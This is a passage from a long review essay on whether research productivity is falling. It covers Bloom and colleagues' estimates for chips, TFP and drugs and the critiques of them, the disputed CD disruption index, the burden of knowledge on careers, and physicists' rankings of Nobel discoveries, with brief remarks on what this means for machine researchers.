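| Listed firms, by sales per employee | 3 decades | −4.5% | 15 | 1.1 |

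Research productivity fell by 5 to 7% a year both in chips and in the whole economy, as the third column shows. The last column differs greatly between them because chips improved more than a millionfold over the period measured, while American TFP only about tripled. At a β of 0.2, each time the transistor count doubles, about 15% more researchers are needed for the next doubling to come as quickly. At the whole economy's β of 3.4, each doubling of TFP raises the number needed more than tenfold.

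The difference between chips and the American economy is clearer if research effort stops growing. By this equation, chips would still have improved about a thousandfold from 1971 to 2014 if the industry had kept its research staff at the 1971 level. If American research effort stayed at today's level and TFP initially grew by 1.5% a year, TFP would take nearly 190 years to double, compared with 46 years if growth stayed at 1.5%.

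Research productivity in chips fell quickly because the industry went through so many doublings in a short time, not because chips were an unusually hard problem. Bloom and colleagues think companies kept paying for more researchers because better chips are useful almost everywhere.

The comparison is imperfect because β depends on the unit of progress. For example, if a chip's usefulness rose as the cube root of its transistor count, so that eight times as many transistors made it twice as useful, β for chips would be 0.6 measured by usefulness, instead of 0.2. TFP already measures economic usefulness, so some of the gap between 0.2 and 3.4 comes from comparing a technical measure with an economic one. This would explain the whole gap only if usefulness rose as roughly the seventeenth root of the transistor count.

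### Drug discovery, where the trend may have turned

In 2012 Jack Scannell and three colleagues reported that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of R&D had halved about every nine years since 1950. The number fell roughly 80-fold over sixty years. They named the trend Eroom's law, reversing the "Moore" in Moore's law.

Bloom and colleagues find a slower decline in drug research, with productivity halving every 20 years between 1970 and 2015. Part of the difference arises because they adjust research spending for growth in researchers' pay instead of inflation, and pay rose faster. Their period also begins after 1962, when Congress first required companies to prove that a new drug works.

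Scannell's explanations show that a fall in research productivity can have several causes at once. A new drug has to improve on every existing one, including cheap drugs whose patents have expired, so past successes make a worthwhile new drug harder to develop even if new molecules are no harder to find. Regulators tighten their rules after each safety scandal and seldom loosen them. Companies also spent heavily on screening huge numbers of molecules against single targets in the body, a method that Scannell's team thought was much less effective than its supporters believed.

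The decline in drug approvals per research dollar stopped around 2010. American regulators approved about 24 new drugs a year in the 2000s and about 50 a year between 2017 and 2024. In 2020 Michael Ringel, Scannell and two colleagues reported that approvals per billion dollars had risen modestly since 2010. They attributed much of this rise to better evidence, often from genetics, about which targets matter in a disease, because it lets companies abandon bad candidates earlier.

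This improvement was real but limited. R&D spending has also grown strongly, so the yield per dollar remains far below that of the 1950s. Many of the newer drugs also treat rare diseases or narrow groups of cancer patients, and a count of approvals weights them the same as a drug for millions of people. Still, sixty years of falling research productivity did not guarantee further decline. Better knowledge of where to look can offset growing difficulty, at least for a while.

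### Does the result depend on what counts as an idea?

The most detailed criticism is of the convention that each idea raises output by a fixed percentage. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues recalculate the chip result in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, assuming instead that each idea adds a fixed number of transistors. Research productivity then rises about 64,000-fold instead of falling 18-fold.

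Guzey and colleagues also object that Bloom and colleagues measure progress inconsistently. For medicine, the paper counts years of life gained rather than percentage increases, because life expectancy has tended to rise in a straight line. But it uses percentages for crop yields, which also rose in a straight line. Guzey and colleagues argue that if researchers choose the unit that makes past progress look steady, that choice guarantees that the measured output of ideas is constant, so measured research productivity falls whenever the number of researchers rises.

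The inconsistency is real, but it matters much less for crops than for chips. Corn yields roughly doubled over the period, so switching from percentages to bushels changes the result by a factor of about two, while research effort on corn seed rose more than twentyfold. In either unit, each corn researcher added far less to yields at the end than at the beginning. For chips, a fixed number of transistors is also a poor unit for an idea, because adding 1,000 transistors to a chip would have been a major advance in 1971 and would be negligible today.

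Philippon's argument that TFP grows in a straight line raises the same question for the whole economy. In its summary of his work, the business school NYU Stern takes this to mean that a falling growth rate is not a sign that people are becoming less inventive. Jones and colleagues add that TFP in other countries and professional forecasters' predictions both fit growth by constant amounts better than growth by constant percentages.

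A forum thread, *Discussion on Thomas Philippon's paper on TFP growth being linear*, relays the objection that exponential growth fits longer periods better than linear growth in a fair comparison, and that the linear fit's advantage in recent data comes mostly from assumptions about random errors. But even if Philippon is right, research productivity still fell. The idea production function gives linear growth when β equals 1 and the number of researchers is constant. The number of effective researchers was growing by more than 4% a year, so linear growth implies a β of nearly 4. Measured by absolute rather than percentage gains in TFP, the productivity of American research fell about 14-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, instead of 41-fold.

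Bloom and colleagues argue that measurement error can't explain the apparent fall in research productivity. Their measures of research effort double every 10 to 15 years, so for research productivity to have stayed level, the true growth rate of technology would have had to double just as often. If official statistics understated growth by one percentage point every year, that constant error couldn't hide such a trend.

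### Patents tell a different story

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, separate two steps that Bloom and colleagues treat as one: research produces ideas, and ideas produce growth. They followed the patents of American firms over 45 years and found that patents per unit of R&D had risen on average. Firms whose patenting grew faster also saw faster growth in output per worker, and this link stayed fairly steady. The growth that patents did not explain declined. This suggests that firms have lost some source of growth other than their inventions.

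Asterisk gives figures from an earlier version of the study. The average firm's ratio of patents to R&D rose by 50% after 1977, but it varied so much that Fort and colleagues could not be confident it had really risen. Breakthrough patents per dollar of R&D tripled. A patent counts as a breakthrough if its wording differs from that of earlier patents and resembles that of later ones. The telephone and the typewriter both meet this test.

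However, patents are an imprecise measure of ideas. In 1982 the United States created a specialised court for patent appeals, which strengthened the position of patent holders. The economists Bronwyn Hall and Rosemarie Ziedonis found that chip makers afterwards took out many more patents per dollar of R&D, largely to bargain with when rivals threatened to sue. A firm that splits one invention among five patents raises its count without any new ideas. The breakthrough measure filters out some of this padding, but a patent that introduces the vocabulary of a fashionable field will also resemble later ones, whether or not it made them possible.

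In Bloom and colleagues' figures for the whole economy, most of the 41-fold fall in research productivity came before the period that Fort and colleagues studied. From the 1980s to the 2000s it fell by a factor of only 1.7. The patent data can be used to challenge the explanation of this last part of the fall, but they don't cover the earlier decline. The two studies conflict most over individual firms, where Bloom and colleagues report steep declines since 1980. However, they measure different things there. Bloom and colleagues track growth in sales and employment, and Fort and colleagues show that such growth has weakened for reasons other than patenting. This helps explain how both sets of numbers could be right.

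### Markets and institutions

An Asterisk article attributes the missing growth to markets. It cites work by Ryan Decker and colleagues, who found that the average firm's productivity kept rising at its earlier rate while less productive firms gained market share. It also cites Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates, who traced the loss of dynamism mostly to lagging firms failing to catch up with the leaders. Better ideas don't raise average productivity if firms don't use them. Investors also seem to value the average patent less than they once did, but they would do the same if the average patent contained a smaller idea.

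Research itself may also have changed. Bloom and colleagues mention that established companies may be shifting towards "defensive" R&D, which protects their position more than it improves their products. The essay *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas* argues more generally that diminishing returns are only one possible explanation for the gap between effort and results, and that the others need checking first.

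These explanations are plausible for the slowdown in growth, but much less so for the whole fall in research productivity. Slower TFP growth accounts for less than a factor of two in the 41-fold fall, and the rest comes from a 23-fold rise in research effort that didn't speed up growth. If ideas were still as easy to find as before, markets would have to have become about forty times worse at turning them into output to explain the whole fall. The explanations fit chips even less well, because the number of transistors on a chip depends little on whether the best firms gain market share. Companies had strong incentives to keep shrinking transistors and did so on schedule, yet the research effort still rose 18-fold.

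The dispute matters for AI because some people expect a large number of machine researchers to revive growth. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* points out that this makes sense if the main constraint is a low yield per researcher, because the economy then needs more and better researchers. If the main constraint is instead getting inventions to users, more researchers, human or machine, would mostly add to the backlog of unused inventions.

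### Who becomes a researcher

Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, attribute part of the decline in output per researcher to a change in who becomes a researcher. When few people do research, they tend to be those with the most talent for it. As research takes up a larger share of the workforce, it draws in people with less talent, and output per researcher falls even if the problems are no harder. They conclude from earnings data that the average ability of researchers has dropped substantially. They call this part of the decline transitory because research cannot keep taking a larger share of the workforce forever, and once that share levels off, average ability should too.

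Bloom and colleagues' count already gives less weight to researchers who earn less. But the adjustment is complete only if pay tracks ability and the price of research talent moves with graduates' pay in general. When a growing research sector bids up the pay of its best people, the same spending buys less talent, and the count of effective researchers is too high. According to Nintil, pay probably doesn't track ability closely in universities, though it does so better in industry. Some of the effect that Ekerdt and Wu describe probably remains after the adjustment, which would make the true β for the economy lower than 3.4.

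Any decline in average ability as more researchers are added need not apply to machines, because the millionth copy of a program is as able as the first. Copies could still duplicate one another's work, perhaps more than people do, since identical programs may be inclined to try the same things.

### What remains after the objections

The table combines the main objections to the figure for the American economy. It shows how far research productivity fell between the 1930s and the 2000s under different assumptions about duplication and the unit of progress, if TFP tripled over that time.

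| Duplication | Each idea adds a fixed percentage | Each idea adds a fixed amount |
|---|---|---|
| None (λ = 1) | 41-fold | 14-fold |
| Moderate (λ = 3/4) | 19-fold | 6-fold |
| Heavy (λ = 1/2) | 9-fold | 3-fold |

The last row applies a correction of a size that Bloom and colleagues call extreme. Even with that correction and the more favorable unit, research productivity fell about threefold. A large enough drop in researchers' average ability could explain the remaining decline, but only in combination with both other corrections. Nobody in this debate disputes that research effort has multiplied and that the percentage growth of technology has not risen with it.

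The size of the fall is much less certain, and so is its cause. A β of 3.4 for the whole economy is best read as a summary of one country's last eighty years. It combines the effects of harder problems, weaker competition, changes in who does research, and whatever TFP fails to measure. Better tools have offset part of the decline, since today's researchers have computers, databases and instruments that nobody had in the 1930s. The essay *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”* argues that people have been getting better at finding ideas while the ideas have been getting harder to find, and that for most of history the first effect was stronger. Research productivity, as Bloom and colleagues measure it, already includes the gains from better tools, so the problems themselves must have become harder by more than the measured decline, unless markets, institutions or the choice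 of researchers account for the difference.

For machine intelligence, the differences between fields matter more than the average. If research on AI resembles research on chips, each further doubling would need only a modest increase in effort, which machines that do research could easily supply. If it resembles the economy as a whole, each doubling would need about ten times the effort of the last, and progress would soon slow even with a vast number of machine researchers. Economists describe this difference with the returns parameter r, which in this equation is roughly λ divided by β. When λ is 1, r is about 5 for chips and 0.3 for the American economy.

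## Citation patterns: whether new work displaces old

Estimates of research productivity need a countable output, such as transistors, bushels or years of life, but most of science has none. Some researchers use citations instead, on the theory that a breakthrough changes what later authors cite. If biologists who cite a new paper stop citing the work it built on, the new paper has probably replaced that work.

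In 2017 Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith turned this idea into the CD index, a score from −1 (consolidating) to 1 (disruptive). To score a paper, they collect the later papers that cite it or any of its references, and sort them into three groups:

- n_i is the number that cite the paper but none of its references.
- n_j is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references.
- n_k is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper.

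CD = (n_i − n_j) / (n_i + n_j + n_k)

Suppose 10 later papers cite the paper but none of its references, 5 cite both, and 25 cite only the references. The score is (10 − 5) / 40, or 0.125, which is mildly disruptive.

If the database loses the paper's reference list and nothing else changes, the 25 papers drop out because nothing connects them to the paper any more, and the 5 that cited both now appear to cite the paper alone. The score becomes 15 / 15, or 1, the highest possible, although neither the paper nor its influence has changed. Any work with an empty reference list and at least one later citation scores 1 for the same reason. Much of the dispute about whether science has become less disruptive is about this effect.

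### A steep fall since 1945

*Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023) made the index famous. Park, Leahey and Funk scored 25 million papers from 1945 to 2010 in the commercial database Web of Science, along with 3.9 million American patents, using the citations each work received in its first five years. They then repeated the main analysis on 20 million papers from four other collections.

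James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62. It replaced earlier models, so biologists who cited it had little reason to cite those too. A 1965 paper by Walter Kohn and Lu Sham, which gave physicists and chemists a way to calculate electronic structure, scores −0.22, because researchers who used the method kept citing the theorems behind it. The work in both papers won Nobel Prizes, so a low score doesn't mean a paper was unimportant.

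The average score in the social sciences fell from 0.52 in 1945 to 0.04 in 2010, and in the physical sciences it fell from 0.36 to zero. Between 1980 and 2010, the average for patents fell from 0.30 to 0.06 in computers and communications, and from 0.38 to 0.03 in drugs and medicine. Most of the drop came early in each series, and the patent scores levelled off after about 2000.

Park and colleagues doubt that scientists are running out of easy discoveries, because it would be odd for such different fields to run out at similar times. That is reasonable, but a fault in the records would also produce similar falls across fields. They rule out a growing number of weak papers as the cause, because the scores fell even in the leading journals and among Nobel-winning discoveries.

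The average disruptiveness of papers and patents fell, but the number of highly disruptive ones stayed nearly constant despite a huge increase in the number published. If the literature doubles about every 17 years, a constant number of disruptive papers means their share halves in the same time. This is why Park could tell AFP (2023) that people are not getting less innovative "as a species", citing mRNA vaccines and the detection of gravitational waves.

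### References that went missing

The original charts showed no bar for scores of exactly 1. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, traced the gap to a bug in the plotting software. The missing bar held about 972,000 papers and 142,000 patents, which still counted towards the averages. When Holst and colleagues left them out, the decline almost vanished for papers and shrank substantially for patents.

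Most works with a score of 1 have no references on record in the databases that Holst and colleagues could check. They picked 100 such papers and 100 such patents at random, opened the original documents, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did have references. If errors of this kind were more common in older records, average scores would fall as the records improved, even if science itself had not changed.

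The 2024 preprint concluded that the famous curves reflected better record-keeping rather than declining disruption. *Nature* published the critique on 12 August 2026 under a softer title, *Dataset artefacts can partially drive the measured decline in disruption*. Vincent Ginis, who led the work, makes a stronger claim than that title in an announcement by VUB, his university in Brussels. He says almost the entire decline disappears once his team corrects the errors, but adds that this doesn't show science is becoming more groundbreaking.

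*Nature* printed a reply the same day. According to INSEAD, the business school where Park now teaches, the decline remains large and statistically significant even with the critics' own data and model. Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) first address the critics' data in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, the preprint of that reply. Holst and colleagues took their hand-checked papers from SciSciNet, a free alternative to Web of Science. About a fifth of the SciSciNet entries that Park and colleagues could identify are not research. They include millions of editorials and obituaries, 456 *For Dummies* guides and the *Captain Underpants* children's books. Such entries by nature have no references, and their share of the sample fell from 40% in 1945 to 8% in 2010.

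Park and colleagues also looked up the 100 hand-checked papers in Web of Science. It held 48 of them, 45 with their references properly recorded. The other three had never been part of the 2023 analysis.

This is a good answer to the hand-checked sample, but it doesn't settle how many errors Web of Science contains. The sample consisted of papers whose references were missing from SciSciNet, so it provides little evidence about papers whose references are missing from Web of Science. Someone would have to check a random selection of those papers to find out. Some really do have no references, such as Dennis Gabor's 1948 paper on holography, and Park and colleagues object that leaving out every paper with no recorded references would remove some of the most original work in science. Holst told The Economist that his team had reconstructed the Web of Science analysis and that the critique held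 there too. Funk says they did the reconstruction improperly.

### How much of the decline is left

Holst and colleagues proposed a statistical model with a marker for works that have no recorded references. When Park and colleagues ran it on their original data, the predicted score still fell by 0.082 for papers between 1945 and 2010, and by 0.155 for patents between 1980 and 2010. Park and colleagues call the fall for papers large because it is close to the gap between an average paper (0.040) and a Nobel-winning one (0.131).

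A fall of 0.082 is about a fifth of the original falls of 0.36 in the physical sciences and 0.48 in the social sciences. The comparison is rough, because the model also adjusts for other changes in how authors publish and cite. One side can say that most of the original decline disappears, and the other that what remains is large compared with the usual differences between papers. Scores are so close to zero that a gain of 0.082 would move a middle-ranked paper above 93% of the others.

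The index barely separates Nobel-winning papers from ordinary ones. The gap is about 0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1, and Kohn and Sham's paper scores well below the average.

For patents, the decline has a simpler explanation. The 2023 analysis ignored references to patents granted before 1976, so it treated a 1980 patent with thirteen references, all to patents from 1958 to 1974, as having none. Macher, Rutzer and Weder (2026), in *Is There a Secular Decline in Disruptive Patents?*, put the older references back. The average score for 1980 dropped from 0.39 to 0.09, while the average for 2010 stayed at 0.05, so the missing references account for 88% of the decline between those years. They also tried cut-offs of 1986 and 1996, and each time a similar steep fall appeared in the years just after the cut-off.

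A work's score can be misleading even if the database loses only part of its reference list. In the earlier example, suppose the loss means that 3 of the 5 papers that cite both, and 15 of the 25 that cite only the references, no longer count as citing the references. The score then rises from 0.125 to 0.44. The critics' model marks only works with no references, and Park and colleagues ran it on the same patent records, so the fall of 0.155 they still found is probably much too large.

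| Works and method | Period | Average at start | Average at end | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social science papers, as first reported | 1945–2010 | 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| Physical science papers, as first reported | 1945–2010 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.36 |
| All papers, critics' model run by Park and colleagues | 1945–2010 | – | – | 0.082 |
| All patents, references before 1976 missing | 1980–2010 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.34 |
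| All patents, references before 1976 restored | 1980–2010 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Macher and colleagues also dispute the finding that the number of highly disruptive patents has held steady. After a 1999 change in the law, the patent office began to publish applications before deciding on them, and inventors began to cite applications as well as granted patents. Park and colleagues left out the citations to applications. When Macher and colleagues included them and extended the data to 2016, they found that the number of highly disruptive patents had risen since 1980, particularly since 2008.

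The number of highly disruptive papers, which appears steady, may need a similar correction. A paper that scores 1 because its reference list is missing counts as highly disruptive, so if such errors were more common in the early decades, the true number may have grown over time.

### Longer reference lists

Even with perfect records, scores from 1970 and 2020 would not be comparable, because reference lists have grown. The average article in *Nature* had 7 references in 1970, 24 in 2000 and 51 in 2020. Each added reference increases n_k by bringing in later papers that cite that reference but not the article. If the reference list in the example became four times as long and n_k rose from 25 to 100, the score would drop from 0.125 to 0.043, even though the same papers cited the article.

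Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, argue that this mechanism explains much of the measured decline. They support this with a simulation and a comparison within one journal, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which for some years published both ordinary articles and a longer online format with more references. They also analysed 7.8 million articles from 1995 to 2015, controlling for the number of references and citations. The trend in disruptiveness over time was no bigger than noise, with a slight rise between 2005 and 2015.

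This dilution moves both positive and negative scores towards zero, but it can't turn a disruptive paper into a consolidating one. Park and colleagues therefore tested a version of the index without n_k. After they left out works with no references, the average paper in Web of Science still fell 16 places on a scale of 100 between 1945 and 2010.

Petersen and colleagues reply that n_j has grown too, for example because authors cite their own earlier work more often. Longer reference lists would also raise n_j, since an author who cites 51 works is more likely than one who cites 7 to include one of the focal paper's references.

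Both camps also compared real citations with shuffled ones, in which every paper keeps its number of references and citations but the links between papers are random. Holst and colleagues found that the average score fell almost exactly as much in the shuffled data as in the real data. Park and colleagues answered that shuffling leaves n_k nearly intact, so the two curves were bound to look alike. When n_k is left out of the score, the shuffled scores stay flat while the real ones fall. But Park and colleagues also explain that the shuffled scores stay flat because random links almost never connect a later paper to both a work and its references, which keeps the score close to 1 in every year. The flat line is therefore no evidence that the real decline is unrelated to changes in citing habits.

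The evidence from Petersen and colleagues is strongest for recent decades. Their data begin in 1995, after the steepest part of the decline, and exclude papers with fewer than 10 references, a rule that would have removed much of the early literature. Some decline among papers from 1945 to the 1990s remains after every correction so far, but it is much smaller than originally reported, and nobody has shown how much of it comes from changes in how authors cite.

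### Evidence from outside the citation record

*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies of the question and reports that the large majority found a decline. Park, Leahey and Funk are three of its five authors, so this is not an outside assessment. Many of the studies share data and use some form of the same index. At least twenty rely on Microsoft Academic Graph, from which SciSciNet was built. If SciSciNet's records are as poor as Park and colleagues say, those studies add little support to their case.

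Studies that don't use citations are stronger evidence. Donald Bowen and colleagues analysed the wording of American patents and found that by 2010 their disruptive potential had dropped to about a quarter of its peak. James Bessen and colleagues found that leading firms lose their position to rivals less often than they used to. Other researchers have reported declines in Japanese woodblock prints and in recordings of forró, a Brazilian dance music.

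Missing references can't explain these results, though a similar problem may affect some of them. One study of car models from 2014 to 2023 finds that the earlier ones are more disruptive, but the first models in such a collection have no recorded predecessors, much like the patents of 1980. Bessen's result is also more about competition than the pace of discovery, since a dominant firm can hold off rivals while technology keeps improving.

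Park and colleagues also found that the number of different words in paper titles, divided by the total number of words, fell by between 76% and 88% from 1945 to 2010, depending on the field. But this ratio drops automatically as the number of titles grows, because common words recur, so the fall is weak evidence unless the samples are of equal size. The change in verbs is harder to dismiss. "Produce", "determine" and "measure" were among the most common verbs in the titles of 1950, while "improve", "enhance" and "associate" were among the most common in 2010. This fits a shift from finding things to refining them, though it could also reflect a change in how scientists like to title their papers.

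Disruptiveness has risen in some fields. Wu and colleagues list fetal surgery and, after 2014, research on artificial intelligence. They see this as a sign that the general decline is not just an artifact of the index, since a flaw in the index should lower scores in every field. However, papers in a young field have fewer predecessors for later authors to cite, which would also raise their disruptiveness scores.

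### Displacement is not the same as discovery

Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, go further than the critics of the data and reject the index altogether. A paper can score 0.33 with only three later citations, too few to indicate a revolution, if two of the citing papers cite it alone and the third also cites one of its references. In 2010, Iraq had the largest share of papers with positive scores, at 57.5%, followed by Nigeria at 56%, while China had 26.9%. Larrègue and Gingras suggest that researchers in small or poorly funded research systems may cite differently, for instance by replacing international references with local ones.

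This rules out using the index to rank countries. It is less of a problem for comparisons within one field and period, where authors have similar citation habits, and Park and colleagues point to earlier studies in which the scores agreed with expert judgements. But comparisons across sixty-five years have much the same weakness as comparisons across countries, because physicists in 1950 also had different citation habits from physicists in 2010.

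Even if the index were accurate, its average would not measure the pace of discovery, because the average also depends on how many ordinary papers are published. Suppose a field publishes 1,000 papers a year, 50 of which displace earlier work, and later publishes 10,000 a year, 100 of which do. The share falls from 5% to 1%, but the number of papers that displace earlier work doubles. The field now publishes 100 papers for each one that displaces earlier work, up from 20, which is consistent with falling research productivity.

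Knowledge can also grow without displacing earlier work. Kohn and Sham displaced very little, but their method lets chemists calculate the properties of molecules and materials that nobody has made yet. A field that builds mostly on sound earlier work will have low scores however much its researchers discover.

### Crowded fields and settled ones

Johan Chu and James Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, studied how often new papers displace the most-cited papers in a field. They found that in large fields the most-cited papers become entrenched. As more papers come out each year, citations go increasingly to already well-known papers, and a new paper has little chance of joining them. Chu and Evans attribute this to the number of publications. Researchers can't read them all, so they fall back on familiar work, and an unfamiliar idea struggles to attract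 enough attention at once to establish itself.

Their finding doesn't depend on the CD index, so empty reference lists can't produce it in the same way. Habit may still explain part of it, since researchers often cite a classic out of courtesy without having used it. But it is stronger evidence that attention is a bottleneck than the disputed averages are, because it links the slowdown to the size of a field instead of to the passage of time.

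Entrenched papers would also be common in a field that had already answered its main questions correctly. Authors will go on citing the papers that established a theory if it is correct and complete, because new work has nothing to overturn, but also if it is wrong and its critics can't get a hearing. So we can't tell from the citation record whether important discoveries remain to be made.

If good ideas in a field go unread, a program that reads every paper could find them quickly, without any deeper insight than the people who wrote them. It would find little of importance this way if the field has truly settled its main questions.

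## Careers and expert judgement: age, team size and rankings of discoveries

The careers of scientists and inventors can also help show whether progress is slowing, because people have to learn a field before they can add to it. If each generation has more to learn than the last, people will make their first discoveries later or master a smaller part of their field. Discoveries per researcher can then fall even if the field has plenty left to find.

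The economist Benjamin Jones (not the Jones of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*) named this the burden of knowledge. Isaac Newton wrote that he had seen further by standing on the shoulders of giants. Jones adds that one must first climb their backs, and that the climb gets longer as knowledge grows. His example is the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and Stan Mazor helped him develop it, but neither knew how to turn the design into a working chip. They needed Federico Faggin, who was probably the only person in the world who knew how.

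### Later starts, narrower expertise, larger teams

Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*, tested the idea on 2.1 million American patents from 1975 to 1999. Patents don't give inventors' ages, so he found the ages of about 56,000 inventors by matching names and postcodes against a public website of birthdays. He measured specialisation by how rarely solo inventors switched technical field between consecutive patents.

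| Measure | Change | Fields that share the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Inventors per patent | from 1.73 in 1975 to 2.33 in the late 1990s | 36 of 36 |
| Age at first patent | up 0.66 years per decade | 29 of 36 |
| Chance that a solo inventor switches field | down about 6% per decade | 34 of 36 |

The age trend is the least secure of the three. Jones could not see patents from before 1975, so he counted people as newcomers only if they first appeared after 1985 and were between 25 and 35 at the time. That leaves about fourteen years of data, and the people he could match were not a random sample of inventors.

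These trends are more informative together than separately. Jones treats the distance to the frontier as training time divided by the breadth of knowledge mastered. If an inventor trains 10% longer than an earlier one and masters 20% less breadth, the distance has grown by about 38% (1.1 divided by 0.8). The calculation assumes that people spend the extra years learning. If universities are keeping trainees waiting for jobs, training gets longer even though the frontier has not moved.

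A companion paper, *Age and Great Invention* (Jones, 2008), dates the achievements of 547 Nobel laureates and 286 inventors from almanacs of technology by when each person did the work. The average age at the great achievement rose by about six years over the twentieth century, or eight after adjusting for field and country of birth. Using American data, Jones attributes about three of the eight years to population ageing, since an older population has more old scientists, and five to a real change in careers.

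That change came entirely at the start of careers. He estimates that the typical great innovator became active at 23 in 1900 and at 31 in 2000, while output after middle age hardly changed. Laureates were also about four years older when they finished their doctorates at the end of the century than at the beginning.

The world wars provide the best evidence that training matters in itself. Future laureates who were between their first degree and their doctorate when a war broke out finished their training about two years late, so they had to make up the lost time. Those interrupted by the Second World War also made their great achievements two to three years late, but the First World War had little effect on the age of achievement.

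The age at which people do their best work could also rise because the kind of work changed. City AM's *You're probably too old to become a Nobel Prize winner* reports research in which innovators with a new concept did their best work at about 25, while those who built up knowledge by trial and error peaked in their mid-50s. A shift towards the second kind of work would raise the average age even if the required training stayed the same. That shift would not by itself explain why people also earn doctorates later.

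Jones calculates that the later start cut a great innovator's lifetime potential by 30%. Over the same century, a typical research worker's contribution to productivity growth fell by about 70%, and he concludes that shorter careers explain nearly half of the fall. That overstates their share, because the effects of shorter careers and other causes multiply. Shorter careers alone would leave a worker's contribution at 70% of its original level, and other causes must then cut it by more than half to reach 30%.

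### Why deeper fields don't start later

People in knowledge-heavy fields don't start later than people in simple ones, which is evidence against the idea that the burden of knowledge delays careers. Drug patents list 2.91 inventors on average and patents for amusement devices 1.41, yet the average age at first patent is 29 in 31 of the 36 fields.

Jones's model explains this through the choice of field. Learning more brings an inventor more ideas but costs more. Fields that demand a lot of learning attract fewer newcomers, so those who enter face less competition, and this evens out lifetime incomes across fields. When incomes are equal, the same amount of education is worthwhile in every field, so people in fields that require more knowledge master a smaller share of their subject and work in larger teams. Rising incomes make a longer education worthwhile over time, but if the required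 knowledge grows faster than education lengthens, each generation is more narrowly specialised than the last.

Jones built the model to fit these facts, so the fit doesn't confirm it. The averages for different fields also can't differ much, because of the age limits of 25 and 35.

The model matters more for what it implies about growth. In it, β, the measure of how much harder each advance makes the next, has two parts, which we can write in simplified form as:

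β = f + w × s

Here f is how much harder ideas become for an inventor whose breadth stays the same, s is the percentage by which inventors narrow when technology improves by 1%, and w is the percentage of output they lose for each 1% reduction in breadth. If s is 0.5 and w is 0.8, the burden of knowledge adds 0.4 to β. Growth statistics show only the total, and Jones points out that the burden looks the same in them as a shrinking supply of ideas.

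### Asking scientists to rank Nobel discoveries

In 2018 Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, and the physicist Michael Nielsen tried to measure the importance of discoveries directly. For an essay in *The Atlantic*, they asked scientists which of two Nobel-winning discoveries in their own field was more important. A physicist might compare the neutron with the cosmic microwave background, the afterglow of the Big Bang. According to Nanopolitan (2018), 93 physicists from leading departments judged 1,370 pairs, and each discovery counted towards the decade when it was made, not the decade of its prize. A decade's score is the probability that one of its discoveries is judged more important than one from another decade.

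Physicists gave their highest rankings to the 1910s through the 1930s, when quantum mechanics transformed their subject. UnHerd describes a second good period in the 1960s and a decline after it. In chemistry and medicine, the second half of the century ranked higher than the first, with no clear trend within the second half.

The scores are relative, so they average about 50% however good the discoveries are. If every decade's discoveries had been twice as important, the chart would look the same. It can show that one decade's discoveries were better than another's, but not how fast knowledge grew.

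The Wolf Report's *Is science stagnant, a rant* is hostile but gives useful details about the survey. About 1,000 physicists received it and fewer than a tenth answered. Each was given 20 pairs of discoveries to compare and could skip those they didn't know, which removed about a quarter of the comparisons. Nobody checked whether the same people would give the same answers later. The small sample is acceptable for a chart by decade, because each decade appeared in roughly 300 comparisons, which would put the sampling error of its score near three percentage points if the answers were independent. Skipping may have raised the scores of the weaker decades, since the discoveries physicists didn't know were probably not the greatest.

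Hindsight is a more serious problem. By 2018, scientists had had 86 years to see how important the neutron was, and only 33 to judge a discovery from 1985. But chemists and life scientists judged with the same hindsight and still preferred discoveries from the later half of the century, so hindsight can't fully explain the result for physics.

The prizes also limit how much work can be recognised, since each science gets one a year, shared by at most three people. The Scientist's *Has Science Outgrown the Nobels?* discusses this rule in connection with the Higgs boson. The 2013 physics prize went to two theorists who had predicted the particle in 1964, so on Collison and Nielsen's dating it would count for the 1960s. Physics World (2020) reports an analysis by John Ioannidis and colleagues, who found that the committees favour a narrow range of fields, including particle and atomic physics,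 and that prize-winning work may have had far less impact than other discoveries of its time.

The number of prizes stayed the same while the number of scientists multiplied, so the flat scores in chemistry and medicine may mean that good discoveries have become rarer per scientist. Otherwise, the best ten discoveries out of a much larger number should be better than the best ten out of a small one.

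Collison and Nielsen stopped at 1990 because they counted only three later discoveries that had won a prize, according to the passage reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Science is getting less bang for its buck* (2018). That count looks too low. By 2018 the physics prize had honoured Bose–Einstein condensates (1995), the accelerating expansion of the universe (1998), neutrino oscillations (1998), graphene (2004) and gravitational waves (2015). More post-1990 discoveries have won since, including the 1995 discovery of the first planet found around a Sun-like star, which won in 2019.

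Science prizes come later than they used to. Before the 1970s, about nine in ten of the papers behind them were less than twenty years old at the time of the award, but by 2015 only about half were. Scientific American's *Does Growing Time Lag for Nobels Portend End of Fundamental Discoveries* reports that the physicist Santo Fortunato told an editor physics may be running out of fundamental discoveries. In National Geographic (2014), the astrophysicist Martin Rees concluded instead that a backlog of deserving work is building up. Either explanation would account for the longer wait, but a backlog would only delay recognition, so it doesn't explain why physicists in the survey ranked the 1970s and 1980s low. For physics, the survey is moderate evidence of a decline from an exceptional peak.

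### Telling four explanations apart

These trends fit at least four explanations for a falling yield, which predict different things.

| Why the yield falls | Evidence that would set it apart |
|---|---|
| The easy discoveries are gone | Well-trained and well-funded people in old fields still find little, while new fields do well |
| Training takes longer | Careers start later and narrow, and this reverses when a new theory replaces old material |
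| Experiments grow larger and slower | The yield falls where research needs big instruments or long trials, and holds up in theory |
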